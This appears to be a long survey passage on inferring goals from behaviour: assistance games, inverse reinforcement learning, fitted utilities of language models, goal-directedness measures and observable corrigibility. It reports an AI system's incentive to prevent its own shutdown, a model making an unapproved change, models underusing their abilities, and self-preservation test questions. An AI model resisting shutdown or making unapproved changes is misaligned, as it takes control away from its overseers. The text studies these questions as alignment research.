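Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a large collection of written task descriptions would supply the goals. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

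Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the assistance game to language models without training them to play it. When a request is ambiguous, their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve the assistant's response. The assistant asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a related design that adds and removes candidate goals during a conversation, so nobody has to list them in advance.

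Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, about the same as an assistant that always asks, while asking about one eleventh as many questions. When the prompt also included profiles of other users, it satisfied 56.0%. The profiles act as a rough prior, so this gain suggests how much a better prior can help. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%.

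In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the simulated user and human annotators agreed in 72 of 89 cases on whether the user would accept an answer. No real users took part. The model that REVOIR uses to predict the user was different from the simulated user, but both were language models instructed to act like a person.

Other researchers train language models to ask questions without setting up a full assistance game. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a simulated user is given the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, and the reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from complete specifications and hides parts of them, so the experimenters know what the assistant should find out. Its assistants also learned from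 simulated users, but real users then evaluated them. Hiding part of a known request makes the reward easier to compute, but it doesn't show which details real people leave out.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) observes that most training of this kind uses a language model as the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained as assistants make unrealistic users, because their messages are too cooperative and well organised. An assistant trained with them may overestimate how much it can learn by asking. In the four rooms, asking would look worth 0.4 with a simulated person who errs 5% of the time, but it is worth −0.1 if real people err 30% of the time.

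## Can goals and values be recovered from behaviour?

An assistant in an assistance game uses a person's behaviour to infer what they want. Inferring the reward function behind a policy is called inverse reinforcement learning. If it worked reliably, researchers could also use it to find out which goals training had produced in an AI system. But many goals can lead to the same behaviour, and a system's behaviour also depends on its beliefs and on how good it is at achieving its goals.

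### Many reward functions, one policy

Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) and recognised that it has too many solutions. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and asked which reward functions would make its policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every policy is then equally good.

In the four-room example, suppose the doorway is open but the person only ever uses rooms 1 and 2. If they act optimally and each visit to a room earns a fixed reward, then rooms 1 and 2 must be equally good and at least as good as rooms 3 and 4. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for rooms 1 to 4 fit this behaviour, and so do 1, 1, 0.99 and −100. An assistant could safely block the doorway in either case. But if rooms 1 and 2 flooded, the person's past behaviour wouldn't show which of the other rooms the assistant should suggest.

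Mistakes reveal more. Many algorithms assume that the person is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones:

*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ e^(*βQ\**(*s*, *a*))

Here a larger *β* means the person chooses the best room more reliably. If *β* is 1 and the person goes to room 3 ten times as often as to room 4, then room 3 must be worth 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) more than room 4. An optimal person would never visit either room, so we couldn't compare the two rooms' values.

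In a third common model of human behaviour, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus favours plans that still work if some later choices are random. Such a person might take a slow direct train instead of a faster route with several connections they could miss.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between reward functions are invisible under each of these models. One is potential shaping. Give every state a number Φ, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

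*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

At the next step, the person loses whatever they gained by entering a state. Over a whole lifetime these gains and losses cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the person can't affect.

The other difference that behaviour does not reveal is how reward is spread among the possible results of an action, if the average stays the same. Suppose the only way to rooms 3 and 4 is a lift that stops at one of them at random, with equal probability. A ride might be worth 1 wherever it ends, or 4 if it ends in room 3 and −2 if it ends in room 4. The average is 1 either way, so the person takes the lift equally often.

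| Assumed human model | Differences that behaviour can't reveal | What the recovered reward function gets right in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | The best policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

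If the human model is right and nothing in the environment changes, the ambiguity in the last two rows is harmless. But people usually want to infer a goal to predict or guide behaviour in a new environment. If an engineer sets the lift to stop only at room 4, taking it is a good choice under only one of the two reward functions, and no amount of data from the old lift would show which function is right.

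The same thing happens if the discount factor changes. Take potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.90, and let Φ be 0 for room 1 and 1,000 for room 2. The person receives 900 for walking from room 1 to room 2 and loses 100 for each further step spent in room 2. The discounted sum of these shaping rewards is zero with a discount factor of 0.90, about −111 with 0.91, and about 91 with 0.89. If the real rewards are around 1, a nonzero sum this large will outweigh them and determine what the person does.

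Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. They prove that, for any behaviour, some reward functions that fit it equally well will be at distance 1 in a new environment, even if its transition probabilities differ from the original environment's in only one state.

### Separating goals from rationality

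These results assume that we know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens if we don't. They model a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases the person has. To favour the observer, they assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy.

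They first point out that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The person who uses only the near rooms could therefore be any of the following:

| The person | How they choose | Reward in near rooms | Reward in far rooms | Effect of blocking the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
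| Rational | Always the best option | 1 | 0 | None |
| Perfectly irrational | Always the worst option | −1 | 0 | Cuts them off from the rooms that would be better for them |
| Indifferent | Always a near room, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | None |

An assistant can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function compatible with the observed behaviour under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake the assistant could have made.

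When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the policy itself. All three rows of the table come close to this minimum. For instance, the rational person's reward function is just "1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else".

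A description that matches our ordinary judgement of people would probably be longer, because it would have to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one anchoring experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include details like these. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the policy alone doesn't show which choices are mistakes.

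The claim that realistic descriptions are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. But they don't need it to show that simplicity is insufficient. If a realistic planner and reward function fit the behaviour, so does the opposite planner with the opposite reward function, and that description is longer by only a couple of minus signs. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

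This kind of ambiguity doesn't matter in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. Two descriptions of a person may also make the same predictions, but an assistant that acts on the wrong one could do what the person least wants.

### Extra assumptions and extra data

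People often guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to act. For example, we could assume that people choose what is good for them more often than they would by chance. This rules out a perfectly irrational person, but not a rational one who wants to do everything they do, including tripping over a crate. To rule that out, we would also have to assume that nobody wants to trip.

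Another possible solution is to watch the person in more environments, which helps if we already know the planner. Skalse and Abate note that Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity under the maximum-causal-entropy model. In the lift example, watching the person use a lift that stops only at room 4 would tell us whether they like going there. More environments don't help if the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even when the observer knows how the person behaves in every situation. If room 2 flooded and the person moved to room 3, we could extend all three descriptions to cover the move.

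We could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but if we wrote each explanation as a short program for Alice, we could tell them apart, because one program would compute her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.

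Reading the programs this way assumes that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability. In a trained neural network, researchers can read every number but have to work out what the numbers mean. They still have more information about the network than they would have about a person.

### Small errors in the human model

Any practical method has to assume some model of human behaviour, and no such model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate ask which errors the standard models can tolerate. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still rank all policies correctly if it has the wrong value of *β*. It will also find the best policies if people follow a different rule, as long as they choose the best action most often and each of the other actions occasionally. An algorithm that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no errors.

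With any of the three models, an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward function 0.5 or more from the true one, a distance Skalse and Abate call very large. The cause is the same failure to cancel as in the example with rooms 1 and 2. In practice, the assumption about discounting will almost always be somewhat wrong, since many behavioural studies suggest that people don't discount at a constant rate.

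Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also cause large errors in the reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with a *β* of 1 chooses room 3 over room 4 in 50.25% of cases. Room 3 is then worth 0.01 more to them than room 4. If the true figure were 49.75%, room 3 would be worth 0.01 less, and the ranking would reverse. Distinguishing either rate from an even split with the usual 95% confidence would take about 150,000 observed choices.

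These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that their proof about small errors in behaviour depends on people who are nearly indifferent, who may be rare and lose little if an assistant misjudges their preferences. The discounting example needs large rewards that almost cancel out. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to return them, though they are consistent with the behaviour.

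Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's more reassuring theorem about errors in the human model uses the ordinary geometric distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that, by this measure, a reward function can be far from the same function multiplied by two, even though both recommend exactly the same behaviour. They add that a reward function with very small values is close to its negative, which reverses every preference.

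### Fitting utilities to a language model

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about its preferences, which would be impractical with a person. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

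They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not the potential from earlier. If the mean for *x* is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted *μ* and *σ* to some of the answers and tested them on others.

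The fit improved with model size. Larger models also gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

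Mazeika and colleagues found some disturbing preferences. In comparisons of outcomes involving different numbers of lives, GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. The researchers also report that asking the same model directly whether it values one country's people over another's may produce a denial.

Mazeika and colleagues present this result as a hidden value that direct questions miss. It could also mean that the answer depends on how the question is asked. The forced choice has no option for "these are equally good", so a model that would normally say so has to give a different answer. Mazeika and colleagues did test rewordings that kept the question's meaning, but adding a neutral option would change it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that survey-style measures of language models' cultural values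 were unstable across presentation formats.

The order of the options raises a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always chooses "A", the combined result is 50%, which counts as indifference. That may be a fair reading, since people who don't care may also choose the first option. But it means we can't tell from a low rate of circular preferences how often the order of the options determined the answer.

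Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too. Fitting a utility function to choices assumes that the model, like the rational person in the table, chooses what it prefers, apart from some noise. The fitted function summarises the model's answers compactly and fairly accurately. To count as a goal, the function should also predict what the model does when nobody asks it to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear functions to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, these predictions were nearly as good as the fitted utilities. The network therefore contains this information, but the result doesn't show that it uses the information for anything except answering questions about its preferences.

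### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities predict effort in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on four kinds of outcome. Three were about lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about political policies. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so these models also showed the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found.

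Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models, which couldn't see the promised outcome, judged which text was better in each of 8,400 pairs.

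Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort, against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
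| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The promised outcome made no clear difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to make an effort helped in 25 of them. Larger gaps in utility didn't lead to larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. The models weren't already doing their best under the ordinary prompt, since the effort instruction easily improved on it, but high-ranked outcomes did not.

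Harmful outcomes did make the writing worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes separately from the models' own rankings, as things that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and compared them with a prompt that had no sponsor. The result therefore doesn't show that models respond to bad outcomes but not to good ones in their own rankings. Zhou and Ackerman also removed open refusals before judging, so the weaker writing may be a milder form of the same trained reluctance.

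Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of an incentive. The evidence is strong for effort on these writing tasks, because the interval leaves room for only a small average effect. But a model might care about an outcome and not believe that a sponsor will fund it. It might also care but have learned to write equally well whoever benefits. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model recommends better than how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost.

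### Recovering beliefs instead of goals

Researchers can recover an agent's knowledge of its environment from its behaviour under much milder assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that accept instructions and can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. It proves that such an agent's policy contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

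The method offers the agent a kind of bet. Suppose the agent is a robot, and we want to know how likely it thinks a sticky door is to open when pushed. We give it the goal of pushing the door 100 times and winning a bet, placed with its first action, on whether the door will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If the robot bets on "more than *r*" while *r* is below 70 and switches to "at most *r*" at 70, it is acting as if the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for other actions and states gives a complete model of the environment.

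This works because the experimenters choose the goal, so they know what counts as success and can measure the agent's competence by counting its failures. With the goal and competence both known, the agent's choices depend on what it expects to happen. The environment also limits how wrong those expectations can be, since an agent that badly misjudged the door would lose its bets.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Because the goal is unknown, we can't count the agent's failures, so we have to assume how competent it is. We also have no independent fact to check the inferred goal against. Giving the agent a goal doesn't solve this, because we would then observe how it pursues our goal, not what it would pursue if left alone.

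Richens and colleagues prove that nothing comparable can be recovered from an agent that only handles goals one step ahead, since such an agent can succeed without knowing what happens later. Their theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and can always get from any state to any other. The second assumption fails in the four rooms, because a robot that has blocked the doorway can't unblock it.

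## Can we measure how far a system is pursuing a goal at all?

Arguments about an AI system's incentives usually assume that it has goals. For example, a system trying to achieve something has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it succeeds. *The Veto Variable* (2026) analyses how such a system would weigh human override. The analysis requires only one property of the agent itself, which the paper calls goal-directedness: the agent's behaviour must be close to what maximising some objective would produce.

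Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't test whether a system is pursuing a goal, because it returns a reward function for any policy, even one that chooses actions by coin toss. We need a separate measure of whether a system is pursuing a goal and how consistently it does so.

### Predicting a mouse

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side or the other at even odds. The calculation has four steps:

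1. Draw a causal model, which shows which variables affect which. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's choice, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a candidate utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies from inverse reinforcement learning, one for each value of *β*.
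4. Take the policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, and measure how much better it does than guessing at random.

As a formula, for one decision:

MEG = the maximum over *β* of E[ln *P*ᵦ(action | state) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

Over several decisions, the gains add up. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, so it scores zero for pursuing cheese.

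Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, because *β* adjusts. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, so scores from different environments aren't directly comparable. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero for any utility the system can't affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that always failing is as unlikely to be an accident as always succeeding. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative when the system does worse than random.

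### The robot's goal

In the four-room example, suppose the crate is light on half the days, so the person can push it out of the doorway. The robot still takes one step to reach the doorway and three to reach the corner. The table gives the MEG, in nats per crate, of three robots under three candidate goals. The goal "open and quick" is worth 1 if the person can get through the doorway, minus 0.1 for each step the robot takes.

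| What the robot does | Keep the doorway open | Open and quick | Put crates in corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the corner | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Uses the corner only for heavy crates | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always uses the doorway | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The first two robots behave identically with heavy crates but differently with light ones, so different goals predict their behavior best. The goal of keeping the doorway open scores only 0.35 because it makes no prediction about light crates. The top and bottom rows have the same scores because the third robot fails at each goal exactly as consistently as the first succeeds. With the negative sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, every score in the bottom row would be below zero.

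Consistent behaviour raises a system's MEG score but lowers its effective empowerment. When every crate is heavy, a robot that always uses the corner gets the highest possible MEG score for the goal of keeping the doorway open, while a robot that decides by coin toss gets zero.

### From trajectories to a score

Without access to the policy itself, we can estimate the expectation in the formula by averaging over recorded trajectories. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for a prediction fixed in advance, but choosing the best *β* on the same data biases the score upward. For example, a mouse that moved at random would score about 0.05 on average over ten recorded choices, although its true score is zero. The bias shrinks as more choices are recorded.

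Recordings alone are not enough to find the most random policy at each level of success. Experimenters must also know what other policies would have achieved, so they need to be able to run those policies in the environment. MacDermott and colleagues did this on a laptop, in a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. They tested optimal agents while varying how many squares counted as the goal. They also used a neural network to search for the reward function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

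| Squares that count as the goal | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of a goal. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its behavior better than the true reward does. The search can also miss the best candidate. In the top row, the true reward scores higher than anything the search found.

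An agent that made a random move one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 for a reward found by the search. This is probably because an occasional step off the cliff loses so much reward that the policy used for comparison is close to random everywhere. A low score for a known goal can therefore result from the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them.

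The score also depends heavily on which variables the utility covers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. Whoever measures the model therefore has to choose variables that the text affects.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

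Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such choices make objective measurement impossible. Their first example is an unreachable goal. If the maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good at finding it, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MEG is zero in this case, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This doesn't seem like a serious problem, because a score of zero still means that the goal doesn't help to predict the behaviour.

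In a variant, the mouse collects black holes and ends up in one whichever way it turns. If every policy earns the same utility, the only policy left in step 3 is the uniformly random one, so the score is again zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the result depends on whether we say that the mouse "affects" its utility, but the score is zero under either description. The definition can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese but has no way to get it from a mouse that doesn't care. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

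The objection about how finely we describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. All of these goals predict the same movements, so they get the same score. A new test can separate any two of them, as the light crates did for the robots, but experimenters can always describe the goal more finely than they have tested. *The Veto Variable* replies to this kind of worry that the measure is always relative to a candidate objective, which makes the interpretation explicit. That seems right as far as it goes, since speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. But nobody has a standard list of candidate goals for a language model.

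Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice looking for the same cheese, each choosing its move while watching the other. The causal diagram for this example contains a loop, which the definition doesn't allow. Separating the moves by time would remove the loop, since a mouse can only react to a move the other has already made. But to compute MEG for one mouse, we would still have to know how the other would respond to behaviour the first has never tried. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the effort of solving such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same difficulty arises for an AI assistant, because the people it works with adapt to it.

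### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A system can score low on MEG because it is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the two, and so compared a model's performance with the best it could have done with its own abilities:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

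Suppose a robot told to keep the doorway open succeeds 60% of the time, and a robot acting at random succeeds 50% of the time. If separate tests show that the first robot can get a crate to the corner 90% of the time, its goal-directedness is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25. If 60% is the best it can do, its goal-directedness is 1. MEG is 0.02 nats in both cases.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves that error.

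To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to find one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding similar errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that looked tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build them while some actions went wrong at random, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. They ran each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

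Most models performed worse than their abilities predicted, mainly on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough to the prediction that the data can't rule out full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

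The longer conversation doesn't seem to be the main cause. Gemini models usually did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models organised the work themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still scored well below its predicted score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence for a stable property, though all four tasks involve stacking blocks.

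This measure uses an instruction in the prompt in place of the candidate utility, and the share of achievable performance in place of the gain in prediction. It therefore measures how diligently a model works on an assigned task. A model that pursued another goal effectively could get a low score. The measure also assumes that models try hard on the short subtasks. If a model is careless there too, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies.

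### Looking for the map inside the model

A system might also fail because it has misunderstood its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to check for this by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a complete text map of a grid, and it had to move to a goal square.

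Arghal and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change performance, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

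They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal an average of less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

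Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves are often optimal. The model's moves fitted the real map better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction is at best a rough approximation of the model's internal map. It also isn't clear that the model uses the information the probes found. Replacing the internal activity at a single layer, in the positions the probes had read, didn't change what the model did. Only replacing it in all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain positions in the text.

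Here the share of optimal moves replaces MEG's gain in prediction, and the reconstructed map stands in for the agent's beliefs. The goal is again the one given in the prompt. Researchers could use the probes to learn where a model has located the square it was told to reach, but not whether it has a different goal.

### Systematic and random errors

Another approach is to look at whether a system's errors point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

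Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It would be low for a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal and high for one that failed differently each time.

With only two possible answers and squared errors, the random share of the error equals the model's accuracy. If the robot should keep the doorway open and always blocks it, none of the error is random. If it blocks the doorway one day in five, 80% of the error is random, and if it does so one day in a hundred, 99% is. With more options, the share also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model answers a four-choice question correctly 40% of the time. The random share is 40% if its mistakes all fall on the same wrong answer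 and 60% if they are spread evenly over all three.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation. In every setting, the random share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions were also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a higher random share but about the same accuracy.

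The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of their errors stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a blog post, offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A long argument may be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a feature of the questions rather than the models. The comparison between longer and shorter halves doesn't rule this out.

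Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance does not measure the size of the errors, so a model that was almost always right could count as very incoherent, while a rock would be perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that having a model with little bias and somewhat more variance would be a much better position. A reader's comment on the post points out that the best strategy in some games is to play at random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors would get a MEG of zero for the same reason.

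The paper's team agreed with RobertM that some of the writing overstated the implications. They also said that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured. They measured how consistent errors were across separate runs, but not whether errors within a single run were consistent with each other.

This matters for any definition that assumes a stable goal. If errors are mostly random, a reward function fitted to many runs describes an average, and incentives inferred from it may predict any particular run poorly. Random errors can still be harmful. In Khurdi's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in a minority of runs, so most of that error was random by the two-answer calculation.

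A system can also pursue a strong goal in each run even if its behavior varies between runs. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to put all of that day's crates in the doorway or all of them in the corner. Over many days, it uses the doorway half the time, so half its error is random and its pooled MEG for keeping the doorway open is zero. But within a day, the position of the first crate predicts where the rest will go. To distinguish this robot from one that tosses a coin for every crate, a tester has to record several decisions in the same run, which a multiple-choice question doesn't allow because it ends after one decision.

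## Which parts of a definition of corrigibility can be observed?

An AI system with the wrong goal is less dangerous if people can still correct it. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who decide. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and set out requirements that most later definitions start from. Under these requirements, a corrigible system should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures or report them, and any new systems it builds should also be corrigible. The paper's more formal list adds that the system should have no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

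| Kind of requirement | Examples | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Shuts down when asked, reports a broken off-switch | Logs, and trials in which testers break the switch |
| Incentives | Has nothing to gain by preventing shutdown or deceiving people | Changes in behaviour when testers change what the agent could gain |
| Successors | Any agent it creates also accepts shutdown | Tests of every agent it creates |

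Incentives are hard to infer from a log. Suppose the person in the four rooms has a stop button, and the robot has never covered it in 1,000 runs. The robot may have no incentive to cover the button, or it may have one that was never strong enough to justify the extra step.

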